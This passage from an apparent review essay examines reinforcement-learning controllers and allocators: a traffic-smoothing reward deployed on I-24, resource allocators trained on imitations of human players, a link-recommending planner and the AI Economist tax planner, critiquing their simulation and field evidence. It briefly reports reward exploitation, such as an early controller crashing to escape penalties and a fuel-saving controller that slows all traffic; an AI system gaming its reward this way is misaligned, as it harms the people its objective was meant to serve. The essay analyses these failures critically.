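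where Δv is how much faster the driver is going than the car ahead. Jang and colleagues set v₀ to 35 m/s, the minimum gap s₀ to 2 m, the time gap T to 1.24 seconds, the maximum acceleration A to 1.3 m/s² and the comfortable braking rate B to 2.0 m/s².

With these numbers, a driver following at a steady 10 m/s settles about 14.4 m behind the next car. If that car drops to 8 m/s, the desired gap jumps to 20.6 m and the driver brakes at about 1.35 m/s². Whether the disturbance grows or fades from car to car depends on the parameters. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a closely related controller in the same kind of simulator and chose parameters that make waves grow whenever traffic is slower than 18 m/s (40 mph). There is good evidence that real drivers amplify waves, but the choice of parameters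 still affects every simulated saving, because the more the simulated drivers amplify a disturbance, the more fuel a car can save them by absorbing it.

### The reward, term by term

At each step, the controller that went on the road earned

r = 1 − c₁·a² − c₂·(v − v_plan)² − c₃·(E₁ + … + Eₙ)/n − c₄·P,

where the c's are weights.

- **Acceleration**, a, makes the ride uncomfortable and wastes fuel. Squaring it makes one hard brake cost more than several gentle ones.
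- **Departure from the plan** is the difference between the car's speed v and the speed v_plan suggested by the speed planner, a program on a central server. The planner worked from live traffic data that were about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes, in segments of 500–800 m.
- **Fuel** is the mean rate of consumption over n vehicles. E₁ is the controlled car's own, and the rest belong to the human drivers behind it. In training there were 24 of them, so n was 25.
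- **The override penalty**, P, is 1 when the gap is so small that a failsafe brakes the car, or so large that another fixed rule makes it catch up. Otherwise it is 0.

Lichtlé and colleagues also trained a related controller that set the acceleration directly. Its reward function penalized the hardest braking available, 3 m/s², by 0.18 in a step, and triggering an override by 0.6. The catch-up rule applied when the gap exceeded 120 m or six seconds of driving, whichever was longer.

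The fuel term is a team reward based on the mean fuel consumption of 25 drivers, only one of whom is learning. Suppose all 25 burn fuel at the same rate, and a manoeuvre cuts the controlled car's consumption by 10% but raises each follower's by 1%. A reward based only on the controlled car's fuel would encourage the manoeuvre. But the 24 followers together burn an extra 24% of one car's consumption, more than the 10% saved, so the mean rises and the policy loses reward.

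Even when the reward counts the followers' fuel use, a car can minimize mean fuel use by stopping, because everyone behind it then stops too. The penalty on large gaps is there to rule this out.

The group reward first appeared in the third attempt. Jang and colleagues list five versions of the controller with their simulation results ("mpg" is miles per gallon).

| Version | Fuel counted | Other changes | Result |
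|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own | | Car opens huge gaps, and crashes to escape further penalties |
| 2 | Own | Override penalty | Crashes continue; where the car saves fuel, the traffic as a whole doesn't |
| 3 | Own and 24 followers | Longer horizon; car sees the leader's past speeds | No crashes; mpg up 20% for all traffic, 27% for the car |
| 4 | Own and 24 followers | Small gap penalty; planner's target speed | Reasonable gaps; mpg up 23% for all traffic, 27% for the car |
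| 5 (deployed) | Own and 24 followers | Adjusts cruise control; no longer sees the gap | Reasonable gaps; mpg up 23% for all traffic |

The step from version 2 to version 3 is the project's best evidence about the reward, but three things changed at once, and the longer horizon could easily matter as much as the followers' fuel. A disturbance takes time to travel down a line of cars, so a short horizon gives a policy little reward for preventing one. Training two policies that differed only in the fuel term would have separated these effects. This would have been practical, since a training run for the related controller took about six hours on 90 processors.

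### One trained car, copied

Only one car in the simulator learned. The researchers trained it with a standard single-agent algorithm and then copied the trained network into the fleet, where the cars exchanged no messages. The MegaVanderTest therefore tested a reward computed over a group, but it can't show whether several agents would learn to cooperate. Lichtlé and colleagues leave multi-agent training to future work and suggest that it might help the cars cope with one another.

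The simulated road has a single lane. The lead car replays speeds recorded by an instrumented car on I-24. The controlled car follows it, and the 24 IDM drivers follow the controlled car. This setup runs much faster than a simulation of the whole motorway, and the waves that reach the controlled car come from real traffic. The related controller was trained on 50-second pieces of four recorded drives, chosen because they contained waves.

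Much of the information in the reward is available only in this simulator. On the road, a Rogue could not measure how much fuel the vehicles behind it were using. The reward also penalises bad gaps, but the researchers had removed the gap to the car ahead from the controller's inputs so that the controller could run on more types of car. The network received the car's own speed and recent history, the planner's targets, the current cruise-control settings, and a yes-or-no signal for another car within about 80 m.

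The controller chose a maximum speed and a following distance of one, two or three bars (about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds). The factory cruise control then used those settings to follow the car ahead. According to Jang and colleagues, this let them use nearly 100 cars, whereas controlling acceleration directly would have limited them to a few.

### Savings in simulation, and a controller that drove too slowly

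Jang and colleagues tested the candidate controllers in three simulated scenarios, with 4% of cars under control. These are the results with one of the two versions of the speed planner. They deployed the combined controller.

| | No controlled cars | Low-speed controller | Combined controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shockwave: mpg | 37.9 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
| Shockwave: average mph | 40.1 | 39.3 | 39.2 |
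| Bottleneck: mpg | 33.6 | 36.6 | 34.6 |
| Bottleneck: average mph | 11.6 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| Free flow: mpg | 36.9 | 52.3 | 36.8 |
| Free flow: average mph | 71.9 | 47.3 | 72.2 |

The main result came from the shockwave scenario, where fuel use per mile fell by 23%, compared with about 15% under the best hand-written controller. The 23% fall is equivalent to a 30% rise in miles per gallon.

In free flow the low-speed controller also saved a lot of fuel, but by slowing everyone down. Average speed fell by 34.3% with the planner in the table and by 27.5% with the other version. This is an objective gap, because the reward accounts for the time people lose only through the planner's suggestion and the limit on gaps. Few drivers would accept 47 mph on an open motorway to save fuel.

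The researchers solved the problem by adding a second controller for speeds above 60 mph, which left free-flowing traffic almost unchanged. But in the bottleneck, the combined controller cut fuel per mile by only about 3%, compared with 8.2% for the low-speed controller alone and 4.9% for the best hand-written controller. So the learned controller has an advantage in only one of the three scenarios. In a separate simulation of a congested drive, also with 4% of cars under control, it raised miles per gallon by 9.1%.

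These results don't include lane changes. Drivers on a real motorway can move into the gap that a controlled car has opened, and Lichtlé and colleagues also tested their controller with a lane-changing model fitted to I-24 data. With 4% of cars under control, adding lane changes cut the gain in miles per gallon from 20.0% to 15.4% on the recording with the most waves, and from 17.1% to 8.4% on another. The gain rose slightly on the two calmest recordings, and the controller still helped in every case.

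### The test week

The consortium trained 170 drivers so that about 100 cars could be on the road at a time. They drove loops of about seven miles each way between roughly 6:30 and 9:30 a.m. The learned controller was active only westbound, towards Nashville, the direction of the morning jams. Each day a small group tested changes for the next day.

| Day | Main fleet | Trial group | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
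| Monday 14 November | More than 80 cars on factory cruise control | 5 cars with the learned controller | Planner sent default values or nothing; commands took effect late; speed setting went to 59 mph when the car stopped |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 cars | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80 cars with the learned controller | 10 cars | Planner's server offline for about ten minutes; some eastbound positions read as westbound |
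| Thursday | More than 80 cars with the learned controller | 10 cars with a fix for the server fault | Server answered slowly or not at all |
| Friday | 100 cars with the learned controller | None | None listed |

Friday was thus the only day when the full fleet ran with a planner that worked throughout. It is hard to judge how much the failures mattered. In simulation, Lichtlé and colleagues' controller did only slightly worse without the planner (16.9% against 20.0% on the recording with the most waves), but it had the speed and distance of the car ahead as inputs. The deployed controller did not, so it presumably relied more on the planner.

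The researchers also changed the controller after drivers complained. They clipped the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and then to between 20 and 73 mph. The acceleration term in the reward was supposed to keep the ride comfortable, but evidently it wasn't enough.

When a car is moving at less than 15 mph, the upper limit on its speed setting is below 20 mph, and the final clipping step raises the setting to exactly 20 regardless of the network's output. The learned policy could therefore adjust only the following distance in the slowest part of a wave. As with the speed-limit signs, the behaviour on the road came from both the trained policy and a hand-written rule.

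### Traffic behind the test cars

Cameras along four miles of the road recorded about 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning, and the researchers estimated fuel use from speed, acceleration, gradient and vehicle type. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe how much fuel the same traffic would have burned without the test cars. They also reject comparisons between days because traffic varies too much from one day to the next.

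Instead, they compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active test car, in 50 m steps, using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. If the test cars smooth traffic, the effect should be strongest just behind them. Fuel use and speed variation were lowest there and rose with distance.

For one hour on Friday, they also measured how much speeds and accelerations varied among vehicles travelling below 23 m/s (51 mph). They used the determinant of the covariance matrix, which grows as the points plotting speed against acceleration spread out. It was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 m behind a test car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 m behind. The area the points cover is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16% smaller for the closer vehicles.

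A successful controller would produce these patterns, but so, roughly, would an ineffective one if the test cars happened to be in slower traffic, and their spacing gives a reason to expect that. Suppose a test car passes along a lane once a minute. In traffic moving at 10 m/s, the test cars are 600 m apart, so half of the road lies within 300 m behind one of them. At 30 m/s, they are 1,800 m apart, and only one sixth of the road is that close behind one. The near group would therefore contain more slow traffic than the far group even if the test cars had no effect.

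The data fit this explanation, because average speed also rises with distance. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower speeds to the test cars, which slow down to open gaps. That may well be part of the reason, but it would mean that the drivers behind lost time to some of the smoothing.

The fuel comparison is affected most because it uses fuel consumption per second, which tends to be lower in slow traffic anyway. The simulations reported miles per gallon. If vehicles close behind a test car burned 10% less fuel per second but travelled 15% slower, they would have used about 6% more fuel per mile.

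The scatter measure is more reliable because it excludes free-flowing traffic. But it still covers all traffic below 51 mph, from a steady crawl to nearly free flow, and a steady crawl produces little scatter with or without a test car. The figures also come from a single hour and have no uncertainty estimate.

Two further checks were possible with the same recordings. A test car can't smooth the traffic in front of it, so if vehicles just ahead of the test cars varied as little as those just behind, slower traffic would be the better explanation. And on Monday more than 80 of the same cars were on the road with factory cruise control, so the same comparison for that day would show how much of the pattern appears without the learned policy. Jang and colleagues report neither. (Switching the controller on and off at random would have been better than both.)

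The researchers do compare whole days, despite their own warning. On Tuesday, speeds fell into two clusters near 10 and 30 m/s, the slow and fast phases of the waves, while on Friday the clusters were much less distinct. But Tuesday is a poor baseline because the weather was bad enough to keep the main fleet off the road.

### How far the simulated drivers can be trusted

Because the field evidence is so weak, the case for the reward depends mainly on the simulations, and therefore on their IDM drivers. Piccoli notes that the IDM has several mathematical drawbacks. The drivers in this simulator are also more uniform than real people, since they all share the same parameters. Jang and colleagues describe adding random noise to the drivers' accelerations, but the listed settings give that noise a variance of zero.

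In an August 2026 working paper, *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation*, Hickert, Samaei and colleagues argue that supposedly automatic methods for fitting a simulator to real traffic depend on a good deal of manual work that researchers seldom document. To test how well simulators reproduce traffic without that work, they built a benchmark that doesn't allow it, using trajectories from the same stretch of I-24 in the two weeks after the MegaVanderTest.

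The easiest test Hickert and colleagues ran uses a 1.3 km road with 400 vehicles. Its target data come from a simulation, so a close match is possible in principle. The simulator's default settings gave an average speed error of 39.8%, and the best method reduced it to 5.2%. A method that carefully fits the IDM to the recorded behaviour of individual drivers reduced it only to 32.9%, so a more realistic driver model doesn't automatically produce realistic traffic. Accuracy declined as the road grew longer and the traffic heavier. They conclude that on the full four miles, even the best simulations were not valid enough to recreate stop-and-go waves. They add that this is worse than the literature implies, citing work that includes a calibration researchers used in preparing for the MegaVanderTest.

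The result doesn't carry over directly to the simulator that trained the Rogues. Hickert and colleagues tested simulations that have to generate every wave from the flow of vehicles onto the road and their lane changes. The training simulator replays a recorded leader, so its incoming waves are correct by construction. But it uses the IDM to simulate all the traffic behind the controlled car, and that traffic accounts for 24 of the 25 fuel figures in the reward. The simulator is therefore more reliable for the car's own fuel use than for the group's.

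Real drivers can also do things that the IDM cannot. Ji and colleagues report that in earlier field experiments, other drivers moved into the large gaps, and impatient ones tailgated the car that left those gaps. This population gap affects the group reward more than an individual one, because a car trained to help 24 patient followers may have fewer of them behind it.

### How much fuel there is to save

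In a table of earlier results, Ji and colleagues list a 12–16% cut in carbon dioxide (CO₂) for this controller, based on field data. Calculating such a cut requires a baseline, and the baselines available from that week, the more distant vehicles and the other days, have the problems described above.

Their own study estimates the most that smoothing could save under realistic limits. They reconstructed more than 500,000 journeys from speeds measured on this road on 40 weekday mornings between May and July 2024. For each journey, they computed a smoother version that starts and finishes at the same times and places, never overtakes the original car, and never falls more than 0.1 mile (160 m) behind it. They then estimated the emissions of both versions with the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard model.

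The smoother journeys cut passenger cars' CO₂ emissions by 9.8–14.1%, depending on the lane. Daily averages ranged from about 2.5% to 17.5%. Savings were lowest on one of the worst days for traffic, when an incident had closed several lanes, because no gap of reasonable length can absorb a long, deep slowdown. Even a gap allowance of 0.02 mile, about 32 m, saved 6–11%, which suggests that a reward could penalise large gaps quite heavily and keep much of the benefit. Two classes of heavy truck could save 26% and 32%.

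These are calculated savings for a car whose path the researchers planned with the whole journey already known, whereas a controller on the road has only three-minute-old data on the traffic ahead. The savings do not lengthen the trip, unlike the low-speed controller's savings in free flow. The calculation leaves out any fuel saved by the vehicles behind, which Ji and colleagues expect could make the total considerably larger if many cars drove this way.

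## Resource allocators trained on imitations of human players

All 24 drivers behind the simulated Nashville car followed the same formula. Another way to narrow the population gap is to record real people making the relevant choices and train a network to imitate them. The result, a virtual player, can take part in as many simulated games as training requires. (The simulated users in some training schemes for chat assistants rest on the same idea.)

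Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities used virtual players to train an allocator, a program that decides how much of a shared resource each person receives. They then tested it on new people in four experiments (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*). Players receive a share from the allocator and then choose how much to give back. Only the allocator learns, and its reward is the total that the players take home.

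### From recorded games to a trained allocator

In this method, researchers record people playing, train virtual players on the records, use the virtual players to train an allocator, and test the allocator on new people.

The researchers first recorded 537 four-player games. Some groups played under random allocation, some under hand-written rules and some under an early learned prototype. The variety matters because records of generous allocators alone would contain no data on how people react when an allocator stops giving them resources.

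In each round, a virtual player receives nine numbers that a person would see on the screen: the four current offers, the four amounts that players returned in the previous round, and the size of the pool. It also has a memory of earlier rounds. It assigns a probability to each of ten ranges, from returning 0–10% of its offer to 90–100%. Training raises the probability the network gives to what the recorded person did. In a simulated game, the program picks a random value from the most likely range.

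Besides accuracy, the researchers considered earnings when choosing among the snapshots saved during training. They kept four that earned a lot under the hand-written rules and little under random allocation. The virtual groups therefore reflect some judgement by the researchers about what a plausible group looks like, as well as the data.

The allocator receives the size of the pool and the previous round's offers and returns. It divides the pool into five shares, one for each player and one that stays in the pool. Its network can respond to what each player did, regardless of which of the four seats the player occupies. Its reward is the surplus, which is the total the four players keep over 40 rounds.

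This stage uses no human data. The allocator may try offers unlike any in the records, so the virtual players must extrapolate. If they respond to some unusual pattern of offers more generously than real people would, training will steer the allocator towards that pattern, and only a test on people can reveal the problem.

### A pool that four players can empty

The pool R starts at 200 units. In each round, the allocator offers player i an amount eᵢ. The player returns cᵢ, a whole number of units up to eᵢ, and keeps the rest. Whatever the players return grows by 40%, and the pool can never hold more than 200:

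next R = min(200, R − (e₁ + … + e₄) + 1.4 · (c₁ + … + c₄)).

Once the pool is empty, it stays empty. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, a preprint of the same study, show a round in which each of the four players receives 50 and they return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The returns total 42 and are multiplied by 1.4, so the pool falls from 200 to 58.8 in one round.

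A group can keep the pool full by returning 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what it receives. The players together then keep 57 units a round, or nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds. If they keep everything in the first round, they get 200 and the game ends. But each player is tempted to keep more than the group's target allows. If the allocator always hands out equal shares, returning one unit adds at most 0.35 units to that player's next offer.

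*Deep mechanism design* notes that such games often have several equilibria, including some in which everyone sustains the resource and some in which everyone depletes it. An allocator may be able to steer people towards the better ones.

The hand-written rules mix two ways of sharing:

eᵢ = w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ/(c₁ + … + c₄),

where the c's are the previous round's returns and w is the weight on equal shares. Suppose the pool is full and the players last returned 10, 10, 20 and 0.

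| Last return | Equal shares (w = 1) | Half and half (w = 0.5) | Proportional shares (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

(After such small returns, the pool would be full only if the allocator had held most of it back. Had it handed everything out, the pool would be down to 56 and all of these offers would shrink in proportion.)

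With equal shares, a player who returns nothing gets as much as one who returns 20. Proportional shares remove the temptation to return nothing. Because the rule hands out the whole pool, each player's next offer is 1.4 times their last return, as long as the pool is below its maximum. This in effect turns the common pool into four private accounts. But a player whose account reaches zero has nothing to return, so they stay at zero for the rest of the game.

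### Two and a half times the surplus of the best baseline

The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 under each of the three hand-written rules and 40 under the learned allocator. The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when all players end with the same amount and approaches 1 when one player has everything.

| | Equal | Half and half | Proportional | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
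| Games that lasted 40 rounds | 5% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| Gini coefficient | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | just under 0.4 | just over 0.2 |

The learned allocator produced about 150% more surplus than the proportional rule, the best baseline. Inequality was low under the equal and half-and-half rules because most of those groups emptied the pool, leaving everyone with little.

None of the proportional games ended with all four players still active. All four were active at the end of 12 games under the half-and-half rule and either 14 or 22 of the 40 games under the learned allocator, depending on how one reads "55% of these". Koster and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in the average number of active players, so the learned allocator's advantage over the half-and-half rule is mainly in the surplus.

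Simulations by Koster and colleagues (2024) suggest why players earned so much more under the learned allocator than under the proportional rule, even though the pool lasted about equally long under both. When only one virtual player was left, that player tended to return too much. Someone who receives all 200 units and returns 180 keeps the pool full but takes home only 20, and the growth above 200 is wasted. With four players active, the learned allocator brought the average return close to the ideal 71%.

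The human results were also close to those from the virtual players. Koster and colleagues plotted surplus, inequality, the number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out, and the real games fell largely within the simulated range for every rule. They judged the match by eye, without a numerical measure. Even so, this is a much better check on simulated people than either Nashville project had, because the researchers could run the same game with virtual and human players.

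### Why exclusions were short

When a player kept too much, the learned allocator typically offered that player almost nothing for one to five rounds, then made a relatively generous offer. The proportional rule also excludes players who return nothing, but it does so permanently.

A short exclusion lets the pool recover. The allocator gives the available units to players who have been returning them, and their returns grow by 40%. Once the pool is large again, bringing the excluded player back does less harm to the pool and prevents the waste of having one cautious player hold everything. A reward with no term for equality could produce fairly equal results in this way. Among the learned allocator's games that lasted all 40 rounds, those with a higher surplus tended to be more equal.

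The allocator's policy seems to depend on the size of the pool. Koster and colleagues (2024) gave the allocator false readings of the pool in simulated games. When the reading was 90% too low, its offers became about as unequal as those of the proportional rule. When the reading was too high, its offers became more equal.

The researchers also suggest that the allocator coaxes players into returning more, because its offers are most strongly related to what players return in the same round. I find this less convincing, because a player can't return more than the offer, so a larger offer allows a larger return whatever the player's motives.

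### A rule with one number in it

A version of the allocator without memory had done nearly as well, so a formula that depends only on the current pool and the last returns had a good chance of working. Koster and colleagues kept the baseline formula but let the weight on equal shares rise with the pool:

w = (R/200)ᵏ.

They tried many values of k with virtual players, and k = 22 gave the highest surplus. Such a high power keeps w near zero until the pool is almost full.

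| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

An offer below 1 effectively excludes a player, because players can return only whole units. With this rule, a player who returns nothing is excluded whenever the pool is below about 169.

Suppose the pool is full, all four players receive 50, and one keeps everything while the others return 71%. The pool falls to 150. The three cooperative players now receive almost exactly 50 each, and the fourth gets nothing usable. If the three continue to return 71%, the pool stays at 150 and the fourth player remains excluded. If they return everything for one round, the pool refills and all four get 50 again. A lower power would readmit the fourth player sooner but with a smaller offer, and in the simulations, players who came back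 to small offers could not participate properly.

The researchers tested the rule in two of the three experiments that followed.

| Experiment | Groups | Compared | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 per condition (160) | Equal, half and half, proportional, learned | Learned highest |
| 2 | 40 per condition (120) | Proportional, simple rule, learned | Simple rule and learned both above proportional, with no significant difference between them |
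| 3 | 80 per condition (160) | Simple rule, retrained allocator | Retrained allocator higher |
| 4 | 40 per condition (80), three games each | Proportional, retrained allocator | Retrained allocator higher in all three games |

Before the third experiment, the researchers trained new virtual players on 990 games, including games played under the first learned allocator and the simple rule. They then used these virtual players to train a new allocator, which produced slightly more surplus than the simple rule. The simple rule produced less inequality in both experiments.

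The fourth experiment addressed the concern that people had too little experience with the allocator. Each group played three games, averaging 27.5 rounds. Under the proportional rule, the instructions stated that the group could sustain the pool indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer. The surplus still fell from the first game to the third under this rule, but it rose under the retrained allocator.

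### Why players preferred the lower-earning rule

After each game in the second and third experiments, players rated the "manager" on a five-point scale. They rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play with it again. This was true even in the third experiment, where they earned more under the learned allocator.

The result is less paradoxical because each player rated only the manager they had just played with, so nobody tried both and chose the lower earnings. The earnings also differed only slightly, and the simple rule shared them more equally.

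Players also read different explanations of the two managers. Those under the simple rule read that the manager would give to everyone when the field of flowers (the pool) was full, and would otherwise favour those who had returned the most. Those under the learned allocator read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Koster and colleagues deliberately made this message less informative, presumably because they had no accurate short description of the allocator. The ratings therefore reflect the explanation as well as the allocation.

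Players may also have had a good reason to call the learned allocator unfair. Koster and colleagues (2024) found that, unlike the simple rule, it sometimes excluded a player who had just returned a sizeable amount. This may raise the total, but the excluded player cannot see why they received nothing after being generous.

This is an objective gap, since the reward counts only surplus and the players evidently cared about other things. The obvious response is to change the reward, which Koster and colleagues (2024) did in simulation by adding a penalty for inequality. As they increased its weight, both inequality and surplus fell. They did not test any of these allocators on people, so the human experiments compare a learned policy with hand-written rules but do not show which reward would produce the best allocator for people. They could have tested this fairly directly by assigning 40 groups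 to each of several weights, with the same short message for all.

### Votes as the reward

An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), put people's preferences into the reward itself by training an allocator to win votes. The study uses the public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, except that the players may start with different amounts. One "head" player receives 10 coins each round, and the three "tail" players receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The allocator decides how to divide the multiplied pot.

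The researchers compared the trained allocator with three hand-written rules. Suppose the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the three tail players each contribute both of their 2 coins. The pot is then 11 · 1.6 = 17.6 coins.

| Rule | Pot divided | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
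| Liberal egalitarian | By fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule rewards sacrifice, but it can discourage the head player from contributing. In this example, the head player ends the round with 7.5 coins but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. In games with 756 people, tail players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, while the head player's contributions stayed flat.

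Training an allocator to win votes requires virtual players that vote. In pilot games, the researchers found that people's votes depended mostly on how much they received relative to their starting amount, so they made each virtual player's probability of voting for a rule depend on the same quantity. They then trained the allocator to beat the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among hand-written rules.

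Groups of real people played ten rounds under the learned allocator and ten under a rival, then voted. The vote shares set the odds of each allocator being used in a final paid block. Among 2,508 participants, the learned allocator won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned allocator rewarded players for the fraction they contributed, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

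The virtual voters correctly predicted the overall ranking but missed one reversal. When the tail players had only 2 coins, the virtual voters predicted that the trained allocator would narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule with 51.3% of votes, but it won only 43.5% of the real vote.

A further experiment tested whether imitating people helped. The researchers trained a second allocator with the same objective and voting model, but with "rational" players that adjusted their contributions to increase their own immediate return. Of 736 people who tried both allocators, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitations of people. When players started with unequal amounts, the allocator trained with rational players gave most of the pot to the tail players. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. When everyone started with 10 coins, there was no significant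 difference. Of the cases so far, this experiment comes closest to measuring the harm from a population gap, because only the simulated players changed.

The researchers also trained 61 former players to act as allocators and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New players preferred the learned allocator in 63.3% of cases. The human allocators tended to give the tail players too little credit for contributing generously from the little they had.

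In the players' questionnaires, the best predictor of a vote was which allocator the voter expected to do better under personally, so votes are not a neutral measure of what a group wants. With three tail players and one head player, self-interested voting could easily have produced an allocator that took everything from the head player. The head player had some protection because the pot depended on their 10 coins. A minority whose contributions nobody needed would not have that protection, and Koster and colleagues (2022) acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority".

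### A planner that recommends links

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner with virtual players that use short formulas instead of neural networks. A virtual player's chance of cooperating depends on its own disposition, its number of neighbours, and how many of them cooperated. The researchers fitted the formulas to choices people had made in the same game.

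In this game, 16 people play on a network for 15 rounds. A player who cooperates pays 0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains 0.1. The planner recommends which links to make or break, and players can refuse. Its reward combines the group's earnings with a measure of how good its recommendations are.

| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to the network | 11 | 42.8% |
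| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Cooperators grouped together | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Cooperation started at 69.5% on average, so only the learned planner increased it. The rule that groups cooperators together follows the strategy of Shirado and Christakis, whose bots did much better in their own experiment (79.4%). The implementations differ, but the contrast suggests that a strategy's success can depend a good deal on the details of the game.

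The learned planner moved people who defected (refused to cooperate) into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, instead of isolating them. Earlier work had not suggested this strategy. It does not punish defectors financially. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 0.3 a round, while a cooperator with eight neighbours, six of whom cooperate, earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Defectors earned at least as much as cooperators on average throughout the game, yet cooperation rose. Self-interest in the current round can't explain this rise, and McKee and colleagues suggest fairness and conformity as likely motives. A planner trained with purely self-interested agents would probably not have found this strategy.

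Here, too, the researchers could replace the learned planner with a simple rule. Their "encouragement" planner uses only who cooperated and the round number. For example, it recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with 4.8% probability in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, it did about as well as the learned planner. Cooperation fell under two other planners, one that created a similar number of links to the learned planner without regard to who cooperated, and one that created as many links as possible. This ruled out the possibility that the learned planner succeeded just by creating more links.

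In both this study and the common-pool study, the learned network's most useful product was an idea that people could write down and test separately. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) applies the same approach to allocation on larger networks, where players draw on overlapping local pools. But its players are simulated strategies that change by a mathematical rule, so it is unknown whether the resulting formulas would work on people.

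### Taxes learned from self-interested agents

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a tax planner without human data. Four simulated agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Each agent's reward rises with its money, at a diminishing rate, and falls as it works more. The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets in each of ten periods and divides the revenue equally among the agents. Its reward is total income multiplied by an equality score, which is 1 when all agents have the same amount and 0 when one has everything. The agents and the planner learn together, so the agents can adapt to each new tax. Some learned to alternate between high and low incomes to pay less tax.

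In simulation, the learned taxes scored 16% higher on this reward than taxes from the Saez formula, a standard result in tax economics. The researchers then tried a learned tax schedule on US participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

The researchers removed trading from the game because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. They also made building the only action with a labour cost, slowed the game down, and replaced the planner with a single fixed schedule. People earned less than the agents had, so the researchers divided the income thresholds by three to keep all the brackets in use.

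On the measure the planner had learned to maximise, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez taxes and significantly better than no taxes. The 16% advantage did not appear, but this is not a clear failure of transfer, because the fixed schedule was only competitive with the Saez taxes in simulation too. On another measure, which gives more weight to the welfare of poorer players, the learned schedule beat all the alternatives.

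The evidence is thinner than in the common-pool study. The first batch of games involved 58 participants, and the significance test treated each as a separate observation even though four people shared each outcome. The second batch avoided this problem but had at most 17 groups. The researchers also dropped 14 of the 125 games because total income was too low, often due to connection faults. Taxes can also lower income, so excluding games based on the faults would have been safer.

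People also blocked one another's access to resources and trapped one another in corners, which the agents had not done. Zheng and colleagues (2020) attribute this partly to the lack of trading in the human version, since trading had given the agents a reason to leave others free to gather. If so, removing trading for the convenience of human players also changed how they treated each other. In the later journal version, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) list only simulated results among their main findings and say that their conclusions in this simulated economy are not meant for real-world use.

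### Beyond short, paid games

The common-pool allocator is the strongest case of policy transfer so far, but the conditions were favourable. Koster and colleagues trained the virtual players on recordings of people, then tested the allocator on people from the same recruitment site and the same two countries (the UK and the US). Both groups played the same game, so the gap between them was small. The researchers also left out the roughly 10% of games in which someone dropped out. The experiments show that virtual players can predict how similar people respond to a new allocator, but not how well they would predict the responses of fishers or taxpayers.

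The stakes were also small. A player who kept a whole offer of 50, rather than a sustainable 14, gained 36 units, worth 29 pence. The players were anonymous and could not talk, vote or punish one another. Koster and colleagues excluded these options to test what allocation alone could achieve. But communities that share a real resource can often do these things, and a group that can talk might do well under a rule that failed here.

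In simulations by Koster and colleagues (2024), the learned allocator produced more surplus and less inequality when the pool was larger or grew faster, even though it had been trained on only one version of the game. When the pool was smaller or grew more slowly, the allocator and the hand-written rules all did worse, to about the same degree. These results depend on virtual players that were not trained on records of people in such conditions.

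Another limitation is that an allocator's effect may fade over time. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, tested whether a suggested default amount changes how much people take from a common resource. A low default reduced extraction at first, but people ended up taking as much as those who had seen no default. The rising surplus over three games is evidence that the learned allocator's effect does not fade so quickly, though the same group played those games one after another.

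That experiment did not include the simple rule, which players liked better and which has a weakness that experienced players could discover. If the pool is full and three players return everything, their 150 units grow to 210 and refill it, so the fourth player can keep all 50 units every round and still receive an equal share. To trigger an exclusion, the cooperative players would have to keep more for themselves, and to end it they would then have to return more than 71%. Few people are likely to work this out in a 40-round game, but people who depended on the pool for their living would have much more reason to.

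## Prosocial reward terms compared with human groups in the Cleanup game

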